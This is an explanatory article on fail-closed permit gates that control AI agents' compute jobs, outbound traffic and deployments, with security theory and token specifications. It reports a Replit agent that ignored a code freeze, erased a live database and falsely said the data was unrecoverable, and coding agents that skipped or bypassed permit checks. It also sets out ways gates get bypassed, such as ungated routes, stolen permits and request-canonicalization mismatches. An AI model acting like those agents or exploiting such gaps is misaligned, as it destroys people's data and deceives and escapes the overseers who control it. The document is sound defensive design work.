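# Fail-closed gates for AI side effects: permit checks on compute jobs, outbound traffic and deployment changes

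## What a fail-closed gate is

A fail-closed gate is a checkpoint in a computer system that verifies a permit for an action before letting it take effect, and blocks the action if it cannot verify the permit. Computer scientists worked out the main parts of this idea around 1970, when several people began to share one machine and any of them might write a hostile program. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, raise a similar problem because they often hold working credentials for the systems around them.

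A gate controls an agent's side effects, which are the changes its actions cause outside its own computation. An email that a model drafts has no side effect until a person or program sends it. Side effects include starting a job on a company's machines, sending a message and changing a production system (the live system that customers use), and some of them are irreversible.

### One task and three places to stop it

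Suppose a company that develops language models runs an agent to maintain its customer-support model. The model has been giving customers an old refund policy, and an engineer tells the agent to fix it. The agent plans to start a fine-tuning job, which trains the model further on a small set of new examples. The job's code needs a software package that the company does not have, so the agent will download it from a public repository. After the training, the agent will replace the model in production with the new one.

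A gate could stop this plan at three places:

- **Compute admission** is the decision whether a job may start, or go on running, on a cluster (a group of machines that share work). A gate here stands in front of the cluster's scheduler and can stop the fine-tuning job before it occupies a processor.
- **Egress** is traffic that leaves a protected network. Fetching a package may look like an inbound event, but it begins with an outbound request, and an outbound request can carry data with it. A gate here stands at the edge of the network.
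- **A deployment change point** is the step at which new code, model weights (the numbers that training produces), configuration or permissions take effect in a live system. A gate here keeps the old model in service until it has verified a permit for the new one.

Permission at one of these places does not imply permission at another. The job may be harmless but the package malicious, or both may be sound but the resulting model worse than the one it replaces. These places are alike in that many different plans must pass through them to have an effect.

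### Gate, decision point and issuer

People often use "gate" for the whole system, which has several separate components. The gate proper, also called the enforcement point, is the component that an action must pass through and that can stop it. It applies no policy of its own. The decision point holds the rules (for example, that agents may start fine-tuning jobs on up to 64 processors, using data that the privacy team has cleared) and determines whether they allow a particular request. If they do, the issuer produces a permit, which is a signed, machine-checkable statement that a named requester may perform a stated action within a stated time.

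The request for the fine-tuning job passes through them in this order:

1. The agent sends the decision point a description of the job: this code, this data, 64 processors.
2. The decision point establishes which agent sent the request and compares the request with its rules. For some requests the rules may call for a person's approval. If the answer is no, the request ends here.
3. If the answer is yes, the issuer signs a permit for that agent and that job, with an expiry time a few minutes away.
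4. The agent submits the job to the cluster together with the permit.
5. The gate checks the signature, the expiry time and the match between the permit and the job in front of it. If everything agrees, the gate hands the job to the scheduler. Otherwise the job does not start.

The last check matters because an agent could obtain a permit for one job and submit another. The permit specifications explain at length how to ensure that the job matches the permit exactly.

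*Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), a guide from the US standards institute NIST to networks in which nobody is trusted merely for being inside, divides the work in nearly the same way. Its "policy engine" is the decision point. Its "policy administrator" generates the credential, as an issuer does, and also commands the "policy enforcement point", which opens and shuts the path to the resource. In NIST's typical scenario, an employee's laptop requests a connection to a human-resources database. Software on the laptop sends the request to the administrator, which passes it to the engine. If the engine approves, the administrator configures a channel between the laptop and the gateway in front of the database. The requester has no part in the decision in either design, but NIST's gateway receives its instructions directly, over a separate control channel, whereas in the fine-tuning example the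 agent carries the permit to the gate.

NIST notes that some products combine the engine and the administrator in a single service. That seems to lose little, since an issuer that signs whatever the decision point approves adds no judgement. Giving the agent the signing key would be more serious, because the agent could then write its own permits. The second difference, which is more important for AI agents, is that NIST grants access by the session, while a permit as defined above covers one stated action. NIST also accepts that the requester may have been evaluated only "sometime recently". An agent with an open session on the cluster could therefore start a second job that nobody had considered.

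The permit derives from the capability, which *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter has the right to access the object named in it. A permit authorizes a single action rather than access to an object, and it expires.

### Failing closed and failing open

A fail-closed gate blocks an action when it cannot get or verify a decision, because the decision point is down, the network between the components has broken, or the gate cannot obtain the key it uses to verify signatures. A fail-open gate lets the action through in these cases. A gate that blocks a job because the decision point denied it is working normally. NHIMG's *Fail-closed enforcement*, a trade-journal entry on AI agents and other non-human identities, gives the example of an agent that attempts a privileged database action just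 as the approval engine times out. A fail-closed system denies the request, whereas a more permissive one might retry it on trust.

Electric door locks involve the same choice. Greene's *Fail safe vs. fail secure*, an article for people who specify building hardware, describes one design that needs power to stay locked, so a power cut unlocks it, and another that needs power to unlock, so a power cut leaves it locked. Staying locked is usually the cautious choice for a building's outer door because, as Greene suggests, the building shouldn't be open to everyone each time the electricity fails. But people who enter a stairwell during a fire and find that they cannot go further down need to get back onto one of the floors, and they may die if the door has locked behind them. Locks on such doors therefore release on the stair side during a fire alarm or a power failure.

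Which failure is safe depends on whether more harm comes from letting something through or from holding it back. Door locks can also be designed to fail open in some respects and closed in others. Most locks let people out whether or not they let people in, and where building codes require a lock to release, iDigHardware's *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022) describes the requirement as "free egress (not free access)". The stairwell lock that Greene describes stays latched after it unlocks, until somebody turns the lever.

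A designer can split a software gate the same way. For the fine-tuning job, failing closed causes a delay, while failing open could commit a cluster to work that nobody approved. But blocking a request to stop a job that has gone wrong, or to put the old model back, prolongs the harm. The gate could reasonably fail closed for starting jobs, with a separate, well-guarded route for stopping them. Outages at large services show how much can depend on this choice.

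Government standards leave room for both. myctrl.tools' *SC-7(18) Fail Secure* reproduces a NIST security control requiring that the failure of a boundary device, such as a firewall, must not put the system into an unsecure state. STIGViewer's *Fail in Known State* reproduces another NIST control, which connects the system's state after a failure with the organisation's mission and mentions preventing injury.

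To a locksmith, "fail safe" means that the door opens, but in computer security it usually means that access is denied. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives "no access" as the general safe default. ATO Pathways, which lists security requirements for government systems, includes one that treats "fail closed" as another name for failing into a secure state. "Fail closed" and "fail open" are clearer terms because they describe what the gate does without implying that the result is safe.

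### Two roots of the idea

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share, but it had none it was willing to certify for general programming. Guarding the building did not help, because the feared attacker had a legitimate account and could run any program he liked. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed building such systems around a reference monitor. Every time a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be pictured as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the permitted operations in the cells. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) credited the idea of a reference monitor to earlier work by Lampson and by Graham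 and Denning.

The part that lasted is a set of three requirements for the checking mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because an attacker who can alter the check can defeat it. The system must always invoke it; if some programs run without the check, they become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standard. It must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

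Anderson's example of a system that fails the requirements is a commercial computer, the Honeywell 635, with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But programs read and wrote files through the operating system, most of which ran with the confinement switched off, so the hardware did not check every access. If the operating system itself counts as the checking mechanism, that mechanism had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

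An AI agent that can write and run code inside the company is fairly close to Anderson's user with a legitimate account, and the fine-tuning job is a reference to a resource, though on a larger scale than a file. The limits of Anderson's concept also carry over. The concept assumes that the system knows who each user is, that communications are secure and that the hardware works or tolerates faults, so it offers little guidance on what should happen when the checking mechanism itself breaks down.

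The other root, fail-safe defaults, comes closer to answering that. Saltzer and Schroeder listed it among eight design principles and traced it to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, later the chairman of Anderson's panel. The principle is to base access on permission rather than exclusion, so access is denied unless a rule allows it. They argued that the designers of a large system will overlook something, and that the mistake is easier to notice when the rules list what is permitted. Someone wrongly blocked by a missing permission will complain, but when a missing prohibition lets the wrong person in, nobody may notice in normal use. At the company's egress gate, a list of approved repositories would at worst delay the agent's package until an engineer added the right entry, while a list of banned sites would let the agent reach every hostile server that nobody had thought to ban.

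Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about omissions and design errors, but their reasoning extends easily to outages. If an action needs positive permission, a missing answer is not permission, and the action waits. Their principle of complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object. It restates Anderson's demand that the check always take place and explicitly includes start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They offered all eight principles as warnings drawn from experience, not absolute rules.

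### Logs and trained refusals

A log records a side effect after it has happened. If an agent replaces the support model with a worse one, engineers can use the log to see what changed and when, and then restore the old model, but even an accurate log can't help them retrieve customer records that the agent has sent out of the network. Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether reliably recording a breach could replace preventing one. They compared such a record to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get at the papers but will leave visible damage. They doubted that the comparison held for computers, where a clever attacker can undo the signs of tampering. A gate still needs a log, if only so that people can find out later which permits it accepted.

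A gate sits outside the model, unlike a trained refusal, in which the model itself declines a request because developers trained it to. A model that declines to start a forbidden job prevents the side effect as surely as a gate would, but only if it recognises the case and responds as trained every time. A gate gives the same result whether the model has misunderstood its task, followed a malicious instruction in a web page or pursued an aim of its own, provided the model cannot bypass the gate.

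An incident in July 2025 shows a related weakness. According to *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides that gives a second-hand account, the software-business community SaaStr was building an application with an AI agent on the coding platform Replit and had repeatedly told the agent to observe a code freeze. On the ninth day, the agent ran a destructive change directly on the live database, erasing the records of about 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies. It then falsely reported that the data could not be restored. The freeze was an instruction in the conversation, not a refusal learned in training, but both work only if the model follows them. According to the slides, the data was lost because the freeze was "words the model could ignore", one credential gave access to both the test and the live systems, and no code between the agent and the database could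 reject the request.

A gate cannot correct a bad decision. If the decision point approves a fine-tuning job on the wrong data, the issuer will sign the permit and the gate will accept it. Similarly, UT Austin says that an operating system can confine an agent that publishes students' grades, but it "cannot tell a right grade from a wrong one".

### The kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on whether such gates work. The first, security theory, can establish where a gate must be placed to stop anything, but not that anyone has built one there. The second, specifications, defines what a permit contains and what a gate must check, but not whether products comply. The next three are documents about deployed systems for compute jobs, outbound traffic and deployment changes. They show which mechanisms operators can already use, though these were often designed for human engineers and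 ordinary software. The last, outage records, is the best source on the consequences of failing closed or failing open.

Experiments with prototypes test gates against AI agents directly, but in small and artificial settings. Anderson warned in 1972 that when a test team fails to break into a computer system, the system's security is still unknown. The same caution applies to a prototype that stops every attempt made against it. Incident reports that AI developers published in 2026 come last. They concern real agents and real failures, but the developers chose what to disclose, and nobody can rerun the events with a gate in place.

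## Where a gate must stand: the argument from security theory

A permit check protects little if actions can take effect without passing it. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, describes a check he added to Zabriskie, an app he was building with AI coding agents. Every pull request (a proposed change to the shared code) needed a permit file that declared the scope of the change, classified its risk and pointed to evidence that it worked. An automated check looked for the file. Nine times in about three weeks, agents left out the permit, supplied a broken one or bypassed the requirement, and all of that work is now in the main version of the code.

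Many of Meiklejohn's repairs were more instructions to the agents, or scripts that worked only where somebody had chosen to install them. He compares the permit check to a height-limit sign at a parking garage, which a driver can ignore. He needed a check that the agents could not ignore, like the steel bar that stops vehicles over the limit.

After the check was finally working, the app still failed during a concert. A change that added an animation had a permit, a proof file and passing tests, but the tests had examined the page while it was loading, and the page crashed after loading. Reversing the change through the usual process would have meant waiting for the same checks, so Meiklejohn rolled back three releases directly on the hosting platform.

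One developer's account of his own project shows several distinct faults, though it cannot show how common such failures are. Agents could get code into the main version without a valid permit. No separate issuer signed the permits, and Claude, the model he was building the app with, wrote most of the repairs to the check. The evidence in the permit did not show whether the finished page worked. The hosting platform also offered a way into production that bypassed the check. That was useful during the outage, but an agent with the same login could have used it.

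### Four tests for an enforcement point

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), analyses mechanisms that, like the reference monitor, watch each step that a program is about to take and stop the program before a forbidden one. He makes three assumptions explicit. Such a mechanism must receive a correct and complete account of the program's steps, the program must be unable to interfere with it, and it must have enough control to stop the program. If we also ask what a gate can tell from a request, we get four tests for the place where it stands:

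1. Every route to the effect passes through it.
2. The requester can neither alter the gate nor hold credentials that work without it. An agent that has the production password does not need to defeat the gate, because it can log in directly.
3. The request is specific enough there for a decision. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, a formal treatment of when reliance on an AI system is justified, notes that a safeguard can base its decision only on information it observes. Saltzer and Schroeder add that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request.
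4. The effect has not yet happened, and the gate can still prevent it. Basin et al. (2012) separate the actions that an enforcement mechanism can control from those that it can only observe.

The last test rules out some products that sound like gates. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses "mediation" for being present at an action and evaluating it, and "enforcement" only for blocking or changing it. A system could therefore mediate every action without stopping any. *ZeroGate* (2026), which describes a gate for AI agents, makes a similar point about shadow deployment, in which a gate records what it would have decided but lets everything through. A shadow run can uncover missing connections and mapping errors, but it cannot show that the gate prevents anything.

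The gate's position relative to the effect matters, whichever component hosts it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading order that waits in a queue after approval while the agent's trading limit shrinks. Only a check at submission can catch the change.

### Seven candidate places

The table applies the tests to seven places where the company in the refund example might put a gate. The ratings are inferences from how such components usually work, not measurements.

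| Place | Do all routes to the effect pass it? | Is it beyond the agent's control? | Is the request specific there? | Can it still prevent the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | No. Nothing forces an action to follow the instructions. | No. The model may ignore or misread them. | Partly. The prompt describes the task, not the final action. | Only if the model complies. |
| Agent's own process | No. Code that the agent starts may act without the check. | No, if the agent can change its own program. | Yes. The action and its context are both available. | Yes, for actions that reach the check. |
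| Tool call | Only for tools behind the gate. | Yes, if a separate service runs the gate and holds the tools' credentials. | Yes. The call names an action and its details. | Yes, though a tool that runs code may have further effects. |
| Job scheduler | Yes, for new jobs on this cluster. | Yes, if the agent cannot administer the cluster. | Mostly. The request gives code, data and size, but not everything the code will do. | Yes, before the job starts. |
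| Network edge | Yes, for outbound traffic, if the network has no other exit. | Yes, if the agent cannot change the network's rules. | Partly. The destination is visible, but encryption may hide the content. | Yes, before the data leaves. |
| Credential store | Only for actions that need a stored credential. | Yes, if the agent has no other copy. | Seldom. The request names a system, but often not an action. | Only until it hands over the credential. |
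| Release pipeline | Yes, if the agent cannot change production directly. | Yes, if the agent cannot edit the pipeline. | Mostly. The exact files are available, but not how a new model will behave. | Yes, before customers use the change. |

The prompt fails on coverage and control, as the Replit incident showed. A check inside the agent's process has more information, but it depends on the software it is supposed to restrain. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the stop controls of six widely used open-source agent frameworks. Where a framework could pause a run for a person's approval, the pause did not hold back all the run's effects. A gate outside the frameworks did hold them all back, provided every effect had to pass through it.

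Moving the gate lower in the system covers more routes but usually leaves it with less information. *ClawLess* (2026) puts its monitor at the system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system whenever it needs a file, a network connection or another program. Both an agent and its scripts depend on these calls. But a system call that writes bytes to a connection does not show whether those bytes are a refund policy or a customer's address. *Tether* (2026), a monitor for coding agents, therefore has to infer the agent's actions from the calls before applying its rules.

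Compute admission, outbound traffic and deployment changes are good places for a gate because many plans pass through them, operators can run the gate separately from the agent, and requests are fairly concrete by the time they arrive. A gate at compute admission misses what the code does after it starts, as well as any work on machines outside the cluster, such as an engineer's workstation or rented servers.

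An egress gate can stop data from leaving the network, regardless of which program sends it. It cannot prevent effects inside the network, such as the deletion of a database, and an approved destination may still receive the wrong data. A deployment gate lets the company test the finished model that customers will use. But it acts too late to stop data from leaving during training, and passing tests may reveal as little about the model as they did about Meiklejohn's page.

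The credential store is a weak gate, but gates in the other places depend on it. If the agent can retrieve a long-lived production password, it can change production without going through the release pipeline. It is safer for the gate to hold the password and make the approved change itself, without ever giving the password to the agent.

### Every route out of the cluster

Suppose the training examples for the refund task come from real customer conversations, and the company wants a guarantee that no customer record leaves its network without a permit. Once the fine-tuning job is running, its data could reach the outside by several routes:

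- the package download, which goes through a web proxy where the egress gate stands
- a direct connection from the job's machine, if the network allows one
- an internal service that sends things outside on request, such as email or error reporting
- shared storage, from which another program copies files to a backup provider
- a helper program or second job that runs under an account with looser network rules
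- the trained model, which may repeat parts of its training data in its answers to customers

*ZeroGate* gives a similar list for agents that use tools. Its gate must cover retries, alternate credentials, direct calls to a service's programming library, programs started from the command line, and background workers.

The guarantee covers every route by which a record can leave. Let R be the set of these routes and G the set of routes with a working gate. The gates support the guarantee only if every route in R is also in G (R ⊆ G). If the company has gated everything except the shared storage, a record can leave with the backup even though every permit at the proxy is genuine. The company can then claim only that nothing passes the proxy without a permit, which is much weaker than the guarantee it wanted. Gating five routes out of six does not give five-sixths of the protection, because an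 agent whose download fails may try another route simply to finish its task.

*CONTINUITY* (2026), a prototype that protects agents' actions with signed receipts and permits, deliberately demonstrates how a gate can be bypassed. Its test software adds a direct path to the effect and leaves the normal path unchanged. The effect then occurs even though every receipt and permit mechanism on the normal path still works correctly. No language model took part in the test, so it confirms the logic but doesn't show how often an agent would find such a path.

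The company could build a gate for each route, but removing routes is often simpler. It can configure the network so that machines in the cluster have no outward connection except through the proxy, whatever the fine-tuning job's code attempts. It can give the job storage that no backup program reads, and apply the same restrictions to any program that the job starts. Removing routes in this way follows the principle that Saltzer and Schroeder call least privilege, which says that every program should have only the privileges it needs for its work. They suggest using it to decide where to install "firewalls" inside a system.

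The trained model cannot be removed in this way, because the purpose of the job is to make it available to customers. The deployment gate has to cover that route, perhaps by requiring a test for leaked records before it accepts the model. Emergency access belongs on the list too, since someone with a login like the one Meiklejohn used for his rollback can also use it to make a change in production.

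It is hard to list every route. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some obvious and others buried deep inside it, and that a rule against sending works only if the people who write it have identified them all. In Khan's design, the operating system's kernel forces network traffic through the gate, but he acknowledges that a malicious tool could still act through shared files or local communication between programs unless the operator restricts those separately. *ZeroGate* recommends leaving uncovered routes out of any claim about enforcement, and testing the layout of the whole deployment when a gate moves from shadow mode to blocking.

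### What watching and stopping can enforce

Even a gate that covers every route can enforce only certain kinds of rule. Schneider represents a run of a program as a sequence of steps, which may be finite or infinite. Write A(σ) for "run σ is acceptable". He shows that a mechanism that only watches and stops can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

- It applies to each run by itself. A program satisfies the rule exactly when A(σ) is true for every run σ that the program can produce.
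- Later steps cannot repair a violation. If A(τ) is false for a finite run τ, then A(τσ) is false for every continuation σ.
- Every violation appears after a finite number of steps. If A(σ) is false, it is already false for the first i steps of σ, for some number i.

The first condition holds because the mechanism has access only to the actual run, not to other runs that might have occurred. The second holds because the mechanism cannot look ahead. If it let an unacceptable run continue, the program might stop before a later step repaired the run. The third holds because the mechanism must intervene at some definite moment. Computer scientists call rules that meet these conditions safety properties, and each states that some bad thing never happens.

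Schneider's simplest example is a rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The mechanism needs two states. It starts in "no file read", where sending is allowed, and moves to "file read" the first time the program reads a file. From then on, it stops the program if it tries to send. The company could use the same rule to block outbound requests once the fine-tuning job has opened customer records. However, the job runs on a different machine from the egress gate, so the gate would need a reliable report of what the job had opened.

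A gate cannot enforce a rule that something must eventually happen. "No new support model goes live without a permit" is a safety property, and the deployment gate can enforce it. "The company eventually corrects the refund policy" is not a safety property, because the correction might always still come, so the gate could never identify a violation. A gate that blocked all deployments forever would comply with the first rule and leave customers with the wrong policy.

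Adding a deadline does not solve this. If the correction must go live within an hour, a violation occurs at a definite time, so the rule is a safety property. But Schneider points out that a mechanism can stop a program but not the passage of time. His three conditions are therefore necessary but not sufficient. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) applies the same limit to AI systems: a safeguard can suppress only events that the system controls. Since a gate cannot make urgent changes happen, someone such as an on-call engineer has to make sure they do.

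A mechanism that can hold an action and release it later can enforce rules that a gate deciding immediately cannot. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends Schneider's analysis to agents that use tools, and one of its examples is a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A gate that must decide on each payment at once cannot enforce this rule. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it also blocks agents that would have confirmed. A mechanism that holds the payment until the confirmation arrives can enforce the rule.

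*Kairos* (2026) builds a monitor for agents on this principle. The monitor holds proposed effects in a staging area, checks them before they become final, and reports any refusal to the agent so that it does not continue as if the effect had occurred. Staging suits an email better than a package download, because the fine-tuning job cannot continue without the package.

Limits on what a job's output may reveal fall outside Schneider's class for another reason. Suppose the job sends a status message each night, either "finished" or "retrying". If the message depends on whether a particular customer is in the data, it reveals something about that customer. A single run can't show this, because detecting it requires a comparison with another run in which the customer was absent. A mechanism can instead enforce a stricter rule that prevents the leak, such as no outbound messages after the job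 reads customer data, but this also blocks messages that reveal nothing.

### Harm made of permitted steps

Critics of gates can accept all of this and still object that a gate checks the form of an action and not its purpose. In the refund example, the agent may hold separate permits to train on customer conversations, fetch a package and deploy the model. Each request matches its permit. If the finished model then repeats customers' addresses to strangers, permitted steps caused the harm, and the same steps would have produced a good model from cleaner data.

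Rules can cover sequences as well as single steps, which partly answers the objection. *VIGIL* (2026) checks an agent's whole run so far against rules that, for example, require a particular check before an action or forbid data from one source to reach another. *Tether* applies similar rules to coding agents. On two benchmarks, it caught every violation and wrongly flagged 2.3% to 5.0% of acceptable runs. But those figures cover only runs whose actions the system could model, and a harmful plan that nobody anticipated may well contain actions it can't.

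Budgets limit harm without requiring anyone to recognise it. Ray's example is an assistant that may transfer money, with a daily cap on the total sent to each recipient. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and blocks any transfer that would exceed the cap, so splitting a large payment into small ones to the same recipient does not get around the cap. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing rules of this kind, deducts from the quota before the tool runs. The company could cap the processor-hours an agent uses in a week, or the volume of data it sends out.

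Narrower permits also help. A permit to train on one approved file, with names and addresses already removed, would have prevented the leak in the example, whereas a permit to use "support data" would not. However, someone has to prepare that file, and agents with varied tasks will need many such permits.

These measures still depend on people foreseeing what to limit. A budget allows any harm that fits within it, and an agent can spread its actions over several accounts or days unless the limit covers them together. A shared limit also needs a shared record, and *ZeroGate* cautions that copying a gate's database to other machines does not enforce a total across them. This problem is awkward in the refund task because the job, the download and the deployment pass through three different gates.

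Rules about meaning are harder still. A program can add up payments exactly, but deciding whether an email contains personal information takes a judge, often another model, and judges make mistakes. Ray shows that, for a given amount of information, each rate of missed violations comes with a minimum rate of wrongly blocked actions. Combining judges or adding software around them cannot lower that minimum if they all use the same information, although better information may. The result applies to a single decision in fixed conditions, so once an agent responds to being blocked by proposing something else, error rates from runs without a gate may no longer hold.

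Holding an action for a person's approval moves the judgement to someone who may understand the purpose, but does not make that judgement reliable. *Agenra* checks that an approval exists and uses it up, but does not establish whether the reviewer was right. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, likewise accepts that a code change can be wrong even when the authority for it is valid. The objection therefore defeats any claim that gates make an agent's plans harmless, but not the more modest claim that a well-placed gate can limit the agent to particular jobs, destinations and files, and to fixed amounts of each.

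## How a permit is minted and checked: what the specifications say

A gate can hold an agent to one approved job only if the permit identifies that job exactly and the gate checks the requested job against the permit. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has standards for most of the parts a permit needs, because web services have long exchanged signed tokens that state who may use what. The IETF has not adopted a standard for permits that each cover a single action by an AI agent. Several proposals from 2026 address this, and the permit described below combines their ideas with the older standards.

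### From request to signature

The first step in minting a permit is to identify the program requesting it. An agent should not be able to prove its identity just by stating a name, so the platform that runs the agent provides the proof. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on a cluster, can give each program a signed token that specifies the program's account, the service that should accept the token and an expiry time. SPIFFE, a standard that works across platforms, gives each program a name made up of an organisation's trust domain and a path, along with a signed document that proves the name.

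*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) describes a system that takes an agent's identity from its credential and overrides any conflicting name in the request. By default, a requester cannot use a merely claimed name to satisfy a rule that allows an action or to escape a rule that forbids one.

The agent also describes the job it wants to run. The issuer will later hash this description, and a cryptographic hash turns even slightly different texts into unrelated values. Two descriptions of the same job could differ only in whether they list the data or the processors first. The decision point therefore puts the request into canonical form, one agreed way of writing any given request.

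Munoz (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records*, gives a procedure for this. It removes details that vary between retries, such as request numbers and timestamps, removes passwords and access keys, sorts the remaining fields by name and deletes unnecessary spaces. Removing the passwords prevents anyone from using the hash to test guesses at them. But a field that the procedure removes can change after approval without changing the hash, so designers need to be sure that such a change would not alter the action's effect.

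Lee (2026), in *Permit Receipts for Permit-Before-Commit Authorization of AI-Agent and Workload External Effects*, calls this step "a security boundary". A request might give the number of processors twice, first as 64 and then as 640. If the decision point reads the first number and the scheduler reads the last, the company approves 64 processors and the job gets 640, even though the hash matches. Lee asks for explicit rules on repeated fields, default values, number formats and alternative encodings of the same text. He also recommends test cases that include pairs of requests that should have the same hash and pairs that should not.

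The action digest is the hash of the canonical request. With SHA-256, a common hash function, it is 256 bits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second request with the same digest. The decision point applies its rules to the same canonical request and records which version of the rules it used. If the rules allow the job, the issuer adds the digest to a permit and signs it. *Operational permit-receipt gate (ORPRG)*, a patent on gates of this kind, describes an issuer separate from the requester in software and in administration. In that design, a permit that an agent appears to have issued to itself does not count without further proof, such as signatures from several parties.

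### A permit for the fine-tuning job

The example permit uses the format that *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015) defines for signed lists of named fields. The values are invented, and the long ones are shortened.

| Field | Value | Name in a JSON Web Token |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | permit-service | iss |
| Requester | agents/refund-fixer | sub |
| Audience | compute gate of cluster A | aud |
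| Issued at | 10:00:00 | iat |
| Expires at | 10:05:00 | exp |
| Nonce | 7b3e…20c9 | jti |
| Fingerprint of the requester's public key | 5ad2…81f6 | cnf, from a later standard |
| Action digest | 9c41…e07b | none; the company has to define it |
| Policy version | 41 | none; the company has to define it |

The issuer's signature covers all of these fields. The permit has a life of 300 seconds, and the gate allows 30 seconds of tolerance because its clock and the issuer's may disagree slightly. When the agent submits the job, the gate makes nine checks:

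1. **Signature.** The gate verifies the signature with a public key that it already holds. Until this succeeds, anybody could have written the other fields.
2. **Issuer.** Several services in the company may sign tokens, and the gate accepts permits only from the one with authority over compute jobs.
3. **Audience.** The permit must name this gate.
4. **Time.** The gate's clock must read earlier than 10:05:30, which is the expiry time plus the tolerance.
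5. **Requester's key.** The agent signs a short proof with its private key, and the gate checks that the key matches the fingerprint.
6. **Action digest.** The gate puts the job it has received into canonical form, hashes it and compares the result with the digest in the permit.
7. **Nonce.** The gate looks for the nonce in its record of used ones. If the nonce is new, the gate marks it as used in the same operation, so two copies that arrive together cannot both succeed.
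8. **Revocation.** The permit must not be on the list of those that the company has withdrawn.
9. **Policy version.** The rules must not have changed since the issuer signed. If the company has just cut the limit for agents from 64 processors to 32, a permit from before the cut should not work.

If any check fails, the job does not start. Lee also requires a refusal for every malformed, unknown or unsupported state. He orders the checks slightly differently, checking the format first and calculating the digest before checking the signature. The order seldom affects the outcome, because the permit has to pass every check. The nonce is an exception because checking it changes the gate's records. If the gate marked the nonce as used before it checked the key and the digest, anyone with a copy of the permit could use it up by submitting a nonsense job. The revocation and policy checks can safely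 come after the nonce check, since an agent whose permit fails either one needs a new permit anyway.

The table shows what happens when the agent uses the permit in different ways. Except in the replay, nobody has used it before.

| What the agent does | Gate's clock | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Submits the approved job to cluster A | 10:00:20 | Accepted. The job starts and the nonce is now used. |
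| Submits the approved job to cluster B | 10:00:40 | Refused, because the audience is cluster A's gate. |
| Asks cluster A for 640 processors | 10:01:00 | Refused, because the action digest does not match. |
| Submits the approved job to cluster A a second time | 10:02:00 | Refused, because the nonce is used. |
| Submits the approved job to cluster A late | 10:05:30 | Refused, because the permit has expired. |

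In the second attempt, the job matches its digest and cluster B's gate has no record of the nonce, so both checks would pass. Without the audience field, one permit could start the job once on every cluster the company owns. In the third attempt, the agent cannot get the job through by writing a new digest into the permit, because the signature check would then fail.

### Stolen permits and revocation lists

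Suppose a thief copies the permit as soon as the issuer signs it and also has the agent's private key. The gate will accept the permit until its clock reads 10:05:30, so the thief has at most 330 seconds to use it, or 360 if the gate's clock runs 30 seconds behind the issuer's. The thief must also act before the agent does, because the nonce works only once.

A company could instead issue permits that last for months and have each gate download a list of revoked permits every hour. If an engineer revokes a stolen permit just after a download, the gates will keep accepting it for almost 3,600 seconds. That is about eleven times as long, not counting the time the engineer needed to notice the theft.

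Adding the hourly list to the short-lived permit would help only a little. Even if the engineer revoked the permit at the moment of the theft, the next download of the list would have only about a 9% chance of arriving within 330 seconds (330 ÷ 3,600).

Revocation is still necessary for things that last longer, such as the issuer's signing key and the agent's identity. If the company suspends an agent, the issuer stops signing permits for it, and its existing permits expire within minutes. Because permits expire so quickly, agents need an issuer that is working and reachable at all times. A short lifetime also limits only when a job can start, and the job may then run for days.

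### What the token standards cover

Jones and colleagues leave many decisions to whoever uses their token format. All of its standard fields are optional. A service must reject a token whose audience field does not include that service, but a token may omit the field. Services ignore fields they do not recognize, unless the application requires otherwise. A gate built on an ordinary token library could therefore accept the example permit without checking its action digest. The format also allows unsigned tokens, for cases where something else protects the contents.

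Library defaults matter for the same reason. By default, one token library, in a copy hosted by Materialize, requires only the expiry field and allows 60 seconds of clock tolerance. Jones and colleagues suggest a tolerance of no more than a few minutes, but even five minutes would double the life of a 300-second permit. *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, 2020), a later IETF guide to using these tokens securely, recommends labeling tokens with their type, which would stop an agent from passing off a login token as a permit.

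The check on the requester's key comes from *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023). An ordinary web token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who has a copy. Under DPoP, the issuer ties the token to the requester's public key, and the requester sends a fresh proof with every request, signed with the matching private key. The proof includes the time, a unique identifier, a hash of the token, and the method and address of the request. A service can also require the proof to include a value it has just chosen, so that nobody can prepare proofs in advance.

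Fett and colleagues consider key binding sturdier than audience restrictions, which they say have proved "prohibitively cumbersome" for many deployments. They are concerned about a service that receives a valid token and replays it at another service. Key binding stops this because the first service doesn't have the private key. An AI agent, however, may misuse a permit it rightfully holds. The refund agent has its own private key, so only the audience field stops it from using its permit at cluster B.

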